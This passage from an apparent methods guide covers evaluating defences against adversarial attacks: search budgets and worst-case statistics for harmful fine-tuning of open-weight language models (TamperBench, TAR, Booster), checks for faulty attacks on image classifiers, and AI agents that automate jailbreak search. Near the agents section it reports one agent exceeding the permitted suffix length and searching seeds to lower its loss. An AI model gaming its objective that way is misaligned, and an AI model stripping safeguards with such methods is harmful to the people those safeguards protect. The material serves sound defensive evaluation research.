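| 20% | 67% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 14 |
| 5% | 23% | 87% | over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 33% | 87% | 299 |

If an attack works at 5% of the settings in the search range, an evaluator who tries five settings at random will miss the weakness about three times in four. That share depends on the chosen ranges as well as on the defence. If the evaluator widens the learning-rate range from three factors of ten to five and the attack never works at the added rates, the share falls from 5% to 3%.

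If 40 random trials all fail, the same formula gives 95% confidence that fewer than 7.2% of the configurations in those ranges succeed. An attack could still succeed, because the attacker needs only one working configuration and may be able to run more trials.

A configuration can also succeed with one random seed and fail with another, so the evaluator has to divide the runs between new configurations and repeats. Suppose that 5% of configurations can work, and that each of these succeeds with half of its seeds. With 200 runs, testing 40 configurations with five seeds each will produce at least one success 86% of the time, while testing 200 configurations with one seed each will do so 99% of the time. So it is better to run every configuration once and repeat only the most promising. For example, an evaluator with 200 runs could try 175 configurations once, then run the best five with five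 new seeds each.

Before the first run, the evaluator should also write down the rule for choosing the worst-case attack setting, including how much general ability the attacked model must keep. An evaluator who chooses the rule afterwards can make the defence look stronger or weaker by changing the ability threshold.

### TamperBench

The largest published sweep of this kind is TamperBench, in which Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. The models came from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with an automatic grader. The grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

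Eight of the nine attacks fine-tune the model:

- two train on harmless book text, to imitate accidental damage
- two train on harmful questions and answers, one with full fine-tuning and one with LoRA
- one trains on a French translation of the harmful data
- three are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which adds a fixed phrase or framing to the harmful examples so that the model learns to comply when it appears

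For each model and each of these attacks, Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials of Bayesian search, a total of 6,720 fine-tuning runs. They varied the learning rate, number of steps, schedule, prompt format and, for LoRA attacks, the rank. They kept the optimizer (AdamW), the batch size (16) and the set of 1,350 training examples fixed. The ninth attack, Schwinn and Geisler's embedding attack, took seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run, so Hossain and colleagues used one published configuration instead of searching.

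The selection rule excluded every trial in which accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell by more than 10% of its starting value. It then picked the trial with the highest harmfulness score from those that remained.

Every model's worst score exceeded 0.74, and for the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters it was between 0.86 and 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most harmful attack on 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning came close, averaging 0.82 when it updated all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA. An evaluator who swept the settings of only one ordinary fine-tuning attack would therefore have found most of the harm.

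In a smaller test with 30 trials per attack, larger models were no safer. LoRA fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version in the main sweep.

Among the five defended models, only TAR clearly changed the worst case, lowering it by 0.12. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Guessing on these ten-option questions scores about 0.10. Part of the gap came from formatting, because the TAR model gave no letter in 22% of its answers. When a language model judged the content of the answers instead, the score rose only to 0.24.

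This makes the 0.12 hard to interpret. StrongREJECT gives lower scores to vague or unconvincing answers, so a less capable model scores lower even when it complies. The same effect lowers the scores of small undefended models. Qwen3-0.6B-Base refused about as often after the attacks as its 8-billion-parameter relative, but it scored 0.76 on average, compared with 0.84 for the larger model, because its harmful answers were lower quality. TAR did preserve some refusals, though. After the malicious attacks, the TAR model refused 38% of requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model.

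The sweep may also have been too narrow for TAR. The listed search settings don't include warm-up. In the re-test by Qi and colleagues, a long warm-up was part of the configuration that made the attack on TAR reliable. A sweep that included warm-up might have found a smaller difference.

Leaving a setting out of the search is sometimes justified. In a separate test with 70 trials per variant, Hossain and colleagues added two more optimisers to the search for a LoRA attack and found nothing stronger than AdamW. However, if the learning rates stayed between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³, plain gradient descent was unlikely to do well, because it usually needs much higher rates. Increasing the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 did raise the best scores, from about 0.63 to about 0.70.

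### The capability constraint

Qwen3-8B shows why the selection rule needs a limit on lost ability. The model scored 59% on MMLU-Pro before the attack, so under the 10% rule an attacked copy had to score at least 53.1%. Without the rule, the full fine-tuning run with the highest harmfulness score left the model scoring only 18%, probably too low to be of much practical use to an attacker.

Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that an attack may not always have to preserve general ability to succeed. They use the constraint mainly to avoid overfitting to the harmfulness score. Raising the allowed loss from 10% to 20% increased the scores further, especially for two of the smaller Qwen models. Because the threshold affects the results, an evaluator can report the worst case at several thresholds, which requires no new runs.

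The test of general ability should match the harm being studied. When an attack lowered MMLU-Pro scores by at least 10%, scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. But changes in MMLU-Pro scores were unrelated to changes in scores on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, so an evaluator concerned about biological weapons would need to measure biology skills directly.

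A relative limit also works badly for models that are already weak. An attacked TAR model could pass with 16.2% on MMLU-Pro, while an attacked copy of the undefended model needed about 40%. The test had 560 questions, so a score of 18% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The permitted loss was only 1.8 points, so a trial could easily pass or fail by chance. A fixed minimum would be more meaningful, such as the score of the best freely available model without safeguards, because an attacker has little use for a tampered model that scores lower.

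Applying the constraint only after the search can also waste trials. The Bayesian search in TamperBench maximised harmfulness alone, so it could use many of its trials on settings that badly damage the model. If 20 of the 40 trials fail the constraint and each of the others has a 5% chance of success, the chance of finding at least one success falls from 87% to 64%. An evaluator can avoid some of this waste by scoring any trial that fails the constraint as zero, which steers the search away from such settings.

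### Defences tuned for a weaker attacker

Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences and applied each to three models, using the settings that the defences' developers recommended. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Four of the seven changed the average score under malicious attacks by no more than 0.04 on two of the models.

Several of these defences were meant for weaker attackers, so the researchers also tried a LoRA attack limited to 64 steps and training data with only 2% harmful content. They first searched for the strongest version of this attack on each undefended model. They then tuned the defence's settings against that one configuration and ran a new sweep of attacks on the tuned model. The new sweep is essential because a defence tuned against one configuration may fail against similar ones.

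One of the defences was Booster, which trains a model so that a step of harmful fine-tuning reduces the loss on harmful data as little as possible. Against the limited attack, tuned Booster lowered the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B, so a claim based on the Qwen result should name the model. A version of TAR lowered the score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full LoRA attack, all of these defended models scored at least 0.82, with or without tuning.

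The limited attack is very small. If the batch size stayed at 16, its longest run processed 1,024 examples, of which about 20 were harmful. Someone who has downloaded the weights has no reason to accept these limits, since using only harmful data takes no extra effort. The result is more relevant to a company that keeps the weights and lets customers fine-tune its model, because a customer may have to hide a few harmful examples among many harmless ones. It is also relevant to users who train on unscreened data. In both cases, a score of 0.07 after a new sweep is good evidence.

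### Mean, maximum and the worst case for each example

A sweep produces many scores, and the choice of summary can change the conclusion. The main results for TAR were averages over all 28 attacks. Qi and colleagues point out that this gave little weight to LoRA, the most effective type, because only two of the attacks used it.

Suppose that 26 similar attacks each leave a model at 28% on a test of hazardous knowledge, and two LoRA attacks each raise it to 65%. The mean is 30.6%, which looks close to guessing, while the maximum is 65%. Adding another 28 weak attacks would lower the mean to 29.3% but leave the maximum unchanged. Averaging within each type of attack first would keep the similar attacks from dominating the result and give 46.5%, but that still understates the danger from an attacker who knows that LoRA works.

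The revised version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* averages results over seeds. This has the same effect on a smaller scale, because an attacker would keep the best of the resulting models.

One reason to report the mean as well is that it can indicate how much searching an attacker might need. Hossain and colleagues give the average over malicious attacks alongside the maximum partly for this reason. The share of trials that succeed measures this more directly. If two of 40 random trials succeed, an attacker who searches the same way needs about 20 trials on average to succeed once. Multiplying that number by the price of a trial estimates the attack's cost.

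For image classifiers, Athalye and colleagues recommend the stricter count that AutoAttack later used, in which a picture is lost if any attack succeeds on it. Let c(a, x) be 1 if the model labels picture x correctly under attack a, and 0 otherwise. The left side below is the accuracy over N pictures by this count, and the right side is the accuracy under the best single attack:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\min_{a} c(a,x) \;\le\; \min_{a}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} c(a,x)$$

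If one attack defeats the first 50 of 100 pictures and another defeats the last 50, the best single attack leaves 50% accuracy, but taking the worst case for each picture gives 0%. The attacker knows the correct label, so they can check which attack worked on each picture.

The same check is possible when the attacker wants a language model to stop refusing. Someone with five fine-tuned copies can put a request to all of them and keep the most useful answer. An attacker can't do this with multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge, because anyone who could pick out the right answer wouldn't need the model. If five copies answer at random and independently among four options, at least one of them is right on 76% of the questions by chance. For such tests, the evaluator should report the score of the best single copy.

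### Why the highest score is too high

Each score in a sweep contains some error, because the test has a limited number of questions and the grader makes mistakes. The configuration with the highest score is likely to be one that had good luck as well as good settings. Statisticians call the resulting overestimate the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula that, without errors shared by all the candidates, becomes

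$$\text{expected overestimate} = (1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, and h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between configurations. For normally distributed scores, κ is the expected highest value among K draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.16 for five draws and 2.16 for 40. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 and three quarters of their variance comes from real differences, the highest-scoring of 40 configurations looks about 0.054 more harmful than it is. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) notes that the bias is especially large when many candidates are close to the top.

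The evaluator can remove this bias by retesting the winning model on questions that weren't used to select it. New questions remove the effect of luck in the test, but not the effect of a lucky training seed, which produces weights that the attacker can keep and use. A report should give both the saved model's score on the new questions, which shows how harmful that model is, and the scores of models trained from the same configuration with new seeds, which show how reliably the configuration works.

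*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, separates two errors that also apply here. The winner's measured score can differ from its own true value, and a fresh test corrects this. It can also differ from the true value of the best option. A fresh test can't fully correct that error, because the sweep may have passed over a better configuration or never tried it. Apart from ordinary sampling error, the new score is therefore again a lower bound on the worst-case harm.

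In describing their protocol, Hossain and colleagues don't mention repeating runs with different seeds or retesting the highest-scoring setting. Each model's worst score is the highest of up to 321 results, so it is probably somewhat too high. These scores differ by only 0.04 among the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, too little to rank them with confidence. The main finding is more reliable, because even if every worst score were 0.05 too high, all of them would still be about 0.7 or more.

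### Cost and overfitting to a known sweep

Many academic groups could not pay for 6,720 runs, but someone who tests one defence needs far fewer. Forty runs would cost about $130 plus the cost of testing the results, based on the earlier price of about $660 for 200 runs on a model with 8 billion parameters. Cost is a bigger obstacle for large models and expensive attacks. Hossain and colleagues ran fewer trials on their larger models and did not tune the embedding attack.

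Stopping poor runs early can reduce the compute a search needs. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) observes that random search gives every configuration the same amount of compute, including those that start badly. *Hyperband* (2016) instead gives many configurations a little training and lets only the best continue. Stopping early is risky against a defence such as TAR, under which the attacker's loss can stay high for about 500 steps before it falls. A rule that stops unpromising runs after 100 steps could discard every attack that would have succeeded. The evaluator should first run a few attacks to the end to see whether early results predict later ones.

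A group that can run only ten trials can still publish them, along with the ranges it searched and the weights of the defended model, so that others can continue the search. It should then claim only that ten trials failed. It shouldn't assume that attackers' budgets are as small as its own. Athalye and colleagues argue that an artificial limit on the attacker's computing power is not meaningful, and that a defence doesn't become more robust because an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

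Publishing a standard sweep creates a different problem, because developers can tune their defences until they pass it. The tests of TAR were partly open to this. According to *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, the developers settled on many of the test attacks early in the project and added others when those attacks broke intermediate versions of the defence. The final tests therefore included attacks that had shaped the method.

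Training against a known attack can also strengthen a defence against other attacks. When TAR's developers added the attack that combined the retain and forget sets to their training, the average score after all 26 test attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2% (lower is better). Two of the 26 were longer versions of that same attack, but they account for only about 2 points of the 9.7-point drop, so scores after the other 24 must have fallen by about 8 points on average. However, the developers knew all 26 attacks, so the result is weak evidence about attacks they had not thought of.

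A remedy is to keep some attacks for the end. Athalye and colleagues compare running a final adaptive attack, after the defence is complete, to evaluating a model on its test data. If the developers change the defence in response, they need a new final attack. It helps if outsiders run it, with datasets and ranges of settings that the developers haven't seen.

### AI agents that tune attacks

AI agents can now do much of this searching, and they can change the attack's code as well as its settings. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that search for text which, when added to a prompt, makes a language model produce a chosen output. Each agent started with more than 30 published attacks and their results. It repeatedly wrote a new version of an attack, tested it within a fixed compute budget and used the result to plan the next one.

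For comparison, the researchers tuned 25 of the published attacks with Bayesian search, using 100 trials for each. The best agent-designed attack reached a loss about ten times lower than the best of these trials. It also succeeded every time against a model that the agent had never worked with and that was trained to resist prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text that a model reads). The best tuned attack succeeded against that model 82% of the time.

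Most of the agents' progress came from combining published ideas and adjusting settings. The best attack in one run came from a base version with 46 variants that differed only in their settings. Defences tested only with published attacks at their default settings may therefore be weaker than they look, even if nobody invents a new kind of attack.

The experiments also show that the score used for selection can be misleading. During Bayesian search, the loss on the training targets kept falling after the loss on other targets had stopped improving. Against a safety filter released by OpenAI, the published attack with the lowest training loss, 0.01, succeeded on 30% of new requests, while an agent-designed attack with a training loss of 0.30 succeeded on 75%. After about 95 attempts, one agent began to search over random seeds and exceed the permitted length of the added text, which greatly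 reduced its training loss but did not help on new targets.

Other researchers have built similar systems. In *AutoRISE* (2026), an agent edits a program that generates jailbreaks and keeps or reverses each edit according to the resulting score. *Automated Membership Inference Attacks (AutoMIA)* (2026) applies the approach to privacy tests that try to determine whether a model was trained on a particular record. All three systems leave the target model's weights unchanged. Automating attacks that fine-tune the model would take more compute, because every trial needs a training run, but the same loop of proposing, testing and revising could work.

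*Claudini* proposes that surviving such agents should be the minimum requirement for a credible defence. This is reasonable where the attacker has the weights and can run the same software. However, how much a defence's survival shows depends on how capable the agent is, and the agents differed widely. On new targets, the best attack by one agent had a loss of 0.24 and the best by another 3.64, which was worse than the result from Bayesian search. The agents' starting material also mattered. Without the library of published attacks, one agent's best training loss was 2.12 instead of 0.12. A developer who reports that a defence survived an AI agent should therefore name the agent's model, its compute budget and the attacks it had to build on.

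## Telling a failed attack from a defence that holds

When every attack in a sweep fails, either the defence is sound or the attacks are faulty. Running more trials won't show which if they all share the same fault. The evaluator therefore has to test the attack as well as the defence, and most of the tests below need only a few inputs.

### Checks on the attack, in order

The evaluator should first run the same attack code on the undefended model. If the attack fails there, the code is broken. Carlini and colleagues also suggest removing only the parts of the defence that are supposed to provide security and leaving any other added layers in place. If the model still looks robust, those layers are disrupting the attack. If the defence makes random choices, the evaluator can hold them at one value, and the attack should then succeed.

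An attack can pass this check and still fail against the defended model for reasons unrelated to robustness. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test for such failures by planting an adversarial example for the attack to find. They keep every layer of the defended classifier except the last. Around each picture, they sample many points well inside the limit ε and at least one point exactly on it, then train a new last layer to give the two groups different labels. They use only pictures for which the new layer separates the groups perfectly, so each picture is certain to have an adversarial example. An adequate attack should find one for at least 95% of the pictures and do much better than random guessing with the same number of tries.

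Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, and the original attacks on 11 of them failed it. One attack found the planted example for only 4% of pictures. Its code let some of the model's internal averages change during the attack, so the model kept shifting. After they froze the averages and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted example. It also cut the real defence's accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

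The test missed two faulty evaluations. In one, the attack pushed each picture away from the label the model predicted instead of from the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test can't detect this error because its modified classifier always labels the original picture correctly. In the other, random guessing found the planted example more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy.

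The next check is whether the attacker's loss fell. (In this section, a lower loss is better for the attacker, as in fine-tuning.) The evaluator plots the loss at each step for a few inputs. The loss should mostly go down. A flat line may mean that the attack hardly changed anything, as with plain gradient descent in the relearning tests. A jagged line suggests that the steps are too large or the gradients uninformative. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a jagged loss in tests of k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Under 400 steps of PGD, the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. When the researchers averaged each gradient over 20,000 random points near the picture, 100 steps reduced accuracy to 0%.

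Success should also rise with the attacker's budget. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps; if success goes up, the attack had not converged. A larger ε should never reduce success, and with no limit the attack should succeed every time. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, an attacker with ε = 0.5 can turn any picture solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Yet the developers of a defence based on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5. They took the falling accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking, but accuracy above guessing at that ε is evidence of masking. Tramèr and colleagues found that the defence's implementation applied a chain of logarithms and exponentials that made the gradients unstable. They removed the chain, changed the loss and added restarts, and accuracy at ε = 0.031 fell from a reported 57% to under 5%.

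Fine-tuning attacks have no ε to remove, but an evaluator can do something similar by training the model on the test questions and their answers. A run that can't teach the model even those answers is almost certainly faulty. (A high score here says nothing about hidden knowledge.)

An attacker who can compute gradients has all the information of one who can't, so gradient attacks should do at least as well as gradient-free ones on nearly every picture. If a gradient-free attack or plain random noise does better, the defence is probably masking its gradients. This comparison is less useful for randomised defences, because gradient-free attacks also tend to fail against them.

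Large gaps between the success rates of similar attacks are also suspicious. In the developers' own evaluation of one adversarial-example detector, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with a loss based on the gap between logits. Tramèr and colleagues, who would normally expect a difference of a few percentage points, looked at the code and found that its PGD implementation left out the sign function. When a model is confident, the cross-entropy gradient is often 10⁻⁵ or smaller, so without the sign function the attack barely changed the image.

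The evaluator should measure the distance between each altered picture and the original to check that successful attacks stayed within their limits. Otherwise, an error in the attack can make a sound defence look broken.

### Indicators of attack failure

Several of these checks can run automatically. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) lists six ways a gradient attack can fail, with a measurement and a fix for each.

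| Failure | What the indicator measures | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients are unavailable | whether the gradient is zero or its computation gives an error | approximate the gradient of the layer responsible |
| Gradients are noisy | how much the loss varies at 100 points very close to the picture | average over many random draws |
| The code discards a success | whether an earlier step fooled the model but the returned picture doesn't | return the best picture found |
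| The attack stops too early | how much the loss was still improving in the last 10 steps | use more or larger steps |
| The attack ignores part of the defence | whether the picture fools the simplified model under attack but not the full defence | include the whole defence in the loss |
| The attack gets stuck | whether it fails even with no limit on the changes | change the loss |

The indicator for early stopping uses the lowest loss reached so far, written L̂, in a run of n steps:

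$$D = \frac{\hat L_{n-10} - \hat L_n}{\hat L_{\text{start}} - \hat L_n}$$

It gives a warning if D is at least 1%. Suppose the lowest loss is 5.0 at the start, 2.3 ten steps before the end, and 2.0 at the end. The last ten steps then account for 0.3 of the total fall of 3.0, so D is 10% and the attack needs more steps.

The order of the checks saves computation. The evaluator tests the gradients on about ten pictures before running the attack, because unusable gradients would waste the whole run. After the attack, the evaluator checks the next three indicators. If they reveal no problem and the attack is still failing, the evaluator tries the unlimited attack on ten pictures.

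Pintor and colleagues re-tested seven defences whose original evaluations had problems, on 100 images each. They also ran Auto-PGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD from AutoAttack, with both of its losses. The table shows accuracy under attack.

| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
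| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector from *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

For ensemble diversity, the only real fault was that the original attack stopped after 10 steps, and Auto-PGD corrected this on its own. Auto-PGD did worse against k-Winners-Take-All and the random transformations because it doesn't average over noisy gradients. JPEG compression has no usable gradient, so Pintor and colleagues had to run Auto-PGD on the undefended model and try the resulting images on the defended one, but most of them didn't fool it.

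The code had also discarded some of the attack's successful results. In the original attack on the random transformations, this happened for 33% of the pictures. Pintor and colleagues found the same fault in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries.

A warning that remains after the repairs is worth following up. Two indicators still gave warnings for k-Winners-Take-All at 9% accuracy, and Tramèr and colleagues had already brought a version of that defence to 0%. But a warning doesn't show how much further accuracy would fall. Pintor and colleagues also ran Auto-PGD on six more recent models, five of them from RobustBench or its sources, and the unlimited attack failed on at least two of the ten pictures for every model. They called all six evaluations unreliable. That is a fair judgement of the attack, but adversarially trained models such as these have since lost little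 accuracy to stronger attacks. Pintor and colleagues point out that the absence of warnings doesn't prove robustness either, because the indicators detect only known failures.

Two of the indicators carry over easily to fine-tuning: whether an earlier copy of the model was better than the final one, and whether the loss was still falling when the run ended.

### Errors on both sides in one re-test

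*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that drew attention because it seemed to work without adversarial training. The defence makes noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and classifies them using many layers of the network instead of only the last. A rule called CrossMax combines the layers' scores by rescaling them so that no single layer or class dominates, then taking the third-highest score for each class.

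The original evidence included good results under AutoAttack. In addition, when the researchers started from a plain grey image and followed the gradient towards a class, recognisable features of that class appeared. Adversarially trained models often behave this way, so the resulting pictures suggested that the gradients were informative.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its official code and ran the planted-example test on the original evaluation, which passed for only 60% of pictures. They plotted the loss around a picture and found many spikes, most of which disappeared when they fixed the random noise. They then built a stronger attack one change at a time, with ε = 8/255.

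| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same, computed on a copy with a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Same, with gradients averaged over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Same, with more averaging, more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result per picture, with a similarly adapted Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

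On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack succeeded in 52% of cases and the adapted attack in over 85%. Both figures include the 36% of pictures that the model got wrong with no attack, so AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 16 points and the adapted attack by about 50, about three times as much. Extra steps account for some of the difference, but replacing CrossMax required knowing how the defence works.

The first version of this re-test, in November 2024, wrongly reported accuracy near zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) traces the error to the attack, which ran in up to 20 rounds. Each round kept its changes within 8/255 of the picture it started from, but that was the previous round's output instead of the original picture, so the changes added up. Fort measured total changes of about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255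 after three. After 20 rounds they could reach 160/255, enough to hide the picture in noise.

Fort found the error by writing a separate version of the attack, which tracked the total change and gave different results. The attackers quickly acknowledged the error. For the corrected version, they saved the altered pictures to disk and used a second, independent script to test them against the original defence and data. That script should also measure the total change, which takes one line of code and would have exposed the bug immediately.

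Correcting the bug raised the defence's accuracy from near zero to about 14% on CIFAR-100, still far below the original 48%. Fort reported a preliminary figure of over 20% for a larger version of the model. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test the larger models because the models and their training code weren't public. Even if Fort's figure holds, it is about half the score of the best adversarially trained model on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard.

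Fort also argued that some of the successful attacks had changed what the picture shows. A lecture audience, given a short list of labels, agreed with the model that an altered picture of a house showed a road. This is a reasonable objection to counting every changed label as a failure, but the audience saw only two pictures. Zhang and colleagues looked at their own altered pictures and found that some had a visible meaning and others didn't.

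### When a new objective is needed

Better settings can break a defence if the attack is already optimising the right objective. A larger step size had lowered the accuracy of the ensemble diversity defence from 48% to 26%, and Tramèr and colleagues lowered it to 10% by using 250 steps. More steps had no further effect, but three restarts brought accuracy down to 7%. For the pictures still classified correctly, they switched to an attack that starts from a distant, wrongly classified picture and moves along the boundary between labels towards the original. Repeating this attack a few times lowered accuracy to 0%.

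Tramèr and colleagues at least partly broke all thirteen defences they studied, although almost all had already faced some kind of adaptive attack. Often the earlier attack minimised the wrong loss, one that could fall without bringing the attack closer to success.

*The Odds are Odd*, a defence from 2019, shows how tuning can even be counterproductive. It adds noise to a picture and rejects it if the logits change in an unusual way. Standard PGD makes the model as confident as possible in the wrong label, and the detector picks up such abnormal confidence. More steps would tend to make the picture more abnormal. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose an ordinary picture from another class, x_t, and minimised the distance between its logits and those of the attacked picture x′:

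$$\lVert z(x') - z(x_t) \rVert^2$$

The new loss makes the attacked picture look normal to the detector as well as getting the wrong label. The attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the pictures with one source of noise and 10% with ten, compared with the 71.4% its developers had claimed. When the attackers also averaged the new loss over the noise, detection fell to 0%. The developers had tried averaging over the noise too, but with the old loss, and it had helped the attack little.

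Another defence classifies a picture by finding the nearest of several fixed points, one for each class. Its logits were so extreme that cross-entropy worked badly as the attack's loss. Rescaling the logits lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. Directly minimising the distance to each wrong class's point lowered accuracy to under 0.5%.

The hardest case was a set of adversarially trained detectors, one for each class, which labelled a picture with the class that scored highest. The developers' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the correct class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 3. If the attack raises both by 4, its objective improves, but the picture keeps its correct label. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong class at a time and maximised its lead over the others, which reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%.

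An evaluator can often recognise this problem from the loss curve. If the loss doesn't fall, the settings or the gradients are probably at fault. If it falls smoothly and levels off while the success rate stays low, the attack is optimising the wrong objective, and changing the learning rate or the number of steps won't help much. The same happened with language models in the embedding attacks on circuit breakers, where some models agreed to a harmful request, as the loss required, and then just repeated one letter.

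Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". This is still true of a fixed set of attacks such as AutoAttack, which takes no account of how the defence works. But AI agents can read the defence's code, and by mid-2025 several agents combined had broken 37% of the real-world image defences in the benchmark by Carlini and colleagues. An agent doesn't have to invent new algorithms. Tramèr and colleagues needed only known techniques, and the agents in *Claudini* mostly combined published ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) also used stronger adaptive attacks to get past 12 defences for language models, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

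### How long an unbroken defence counts as evidence

The evaluator has to stop attacking at some point. For the set of detectors, Tramèr and colleagues gave three reasons for thinking that 37% accuracy was close to the true figure: the defence and their attack were both simple, running 200 steps with 10 restarts lowered accuracy by only another 1%, and the detectors' gradients produced meaningful images. *Ensemble everything everywhere* has since shown that the last reason is weak, but the other two still hold.

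The time a published defence has gone unbroken is evidence that it works only if somebody has been trying to break it, though people often treat it as evidence regardless. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues counted about one paper re-testing defences for every ten proposing them. There is little incentive to re-test more because, as Carlini and colleagues note in *AutoAdvExBench*, researchers don't usually regard breaking a single defence as a publishable result. Two of the 13 defences that Zimmermann and colleagues examined had no known break until somebody looked closely and broke both.

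A simple calculation shows why attempts matter more than years. Let p be the probability that a new defence is sound, and q the chance that one attempt exposes an unsound one. After n independent attempts have failed, the probability that the defence is sound is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-q)^n}$$

Suppose p, the initial probability that a defence is sound, is 10%, which may be too high given the field's history. If a serious adaptive attack would expose 80% of unsound defences, one failed attempt raises the probability to 36% and two raise it to 74%. If the attempts are default attacks that would expose only 10%, two failures raise it to just 12%. If nobody attacks the defence, the probability stays at 10%, no matter how many years pass. Repeated attempts with the same tool raise it by less than the formula implies, because they are likely to miss the same flaws.

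Adversarial training has the strongest record by this standard. Researchers have attacked it since 2017, and the original CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under attack has fallen by less than two points. Few other defences have faced similar testing, and a new type of attack can make even a long record less relevant. AI agents can now make many of the attempts that people never got round to, so a defence last attacked in 2023 is worth attacking again if anyone still relies on it.

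## A specification of the attacker's budget, with a worked example

A failed attack tells us more about a defence when the attacker made a serious effort, so an evaluator who reports that a defence held should describe the attack in enough detail for others to judge that effort. The form below lists what to include. It works for both classifiers and language models, and most evaluators could complete it in two pages. It starts with the date of the tests and the exact version of the model, because developers often release several versions.

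### The fields and the reasons for them

| Field | Reason |
|---|---|
| Access and tools in scope | Someone who has the weights can use attacks that someone with only a chat window can't. |
| Hard limits in GPU-hours, money or working hours, with a reason for each | A limit means little unless real attackers face it. |
| Data the attacker holds | An attack can fail with unrelated text and succeed with a few forgotten examples. |
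| Settings searched, with ranges, trials and seeds | Five failed trials are much weaker evidence than 200. |
| Whether the best value lay at the edge of a range | If it did, a stronger attack may lie just outside. |
| Stopping rule | A run or a search that ends early can miss a late success. |
| Success measure and capability constraint | The ability that an attacked model must keep determines which attacks count. |
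| Controls: undefended model and reference model | The undefended model shows that the attack works, and the reference model shows how much of the recovery is ordinary learning. |
| Worst case and spread, beside the mean | An attacker keeps the best run, and the spread shows how lucky that run was. |
| Recovery curve | Readers can look up the result for an attacker with a different budget. |
| Who ran the attack and what they knew of the defence | Developers have less reason to break their own work, and knowledge of the defence makes attacks stronger. |
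| Configurations that succeeded | Other researchers can check the result and try the same attack on the next defence. |
| What the evaluator did not test | Readers may otherwise assume that the defence covers it. |

Each limit needs a number and a reason. For example, a specification might allow 2,000 GPU-hours, because the claim concerns groups that can spend about $6,000, and set no limit on days, because nobody can interrupt an attacker who has the weights.

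The question about edges helps evaluators notice when they have searched too narrow a range, which is a common mistake. Chen and colleagues' attack on RMU was stronger at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ than at 10⁻⁵, so an evaluator who searched only up to 10⁻⁵ would have found the best result at the top of the range and missed the stronger attack. The evaluator should widen the range until the best value lies inside it, or report that the best value was at the edge.

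The stopping rule applies to the whole search as well as to each run. An evaluator who stops at the first success has shown that the defence can fail, but the score from that run isn't the worst case. An evaluator who doesn't fix the number of trials in advance can stop whenever the results look good.

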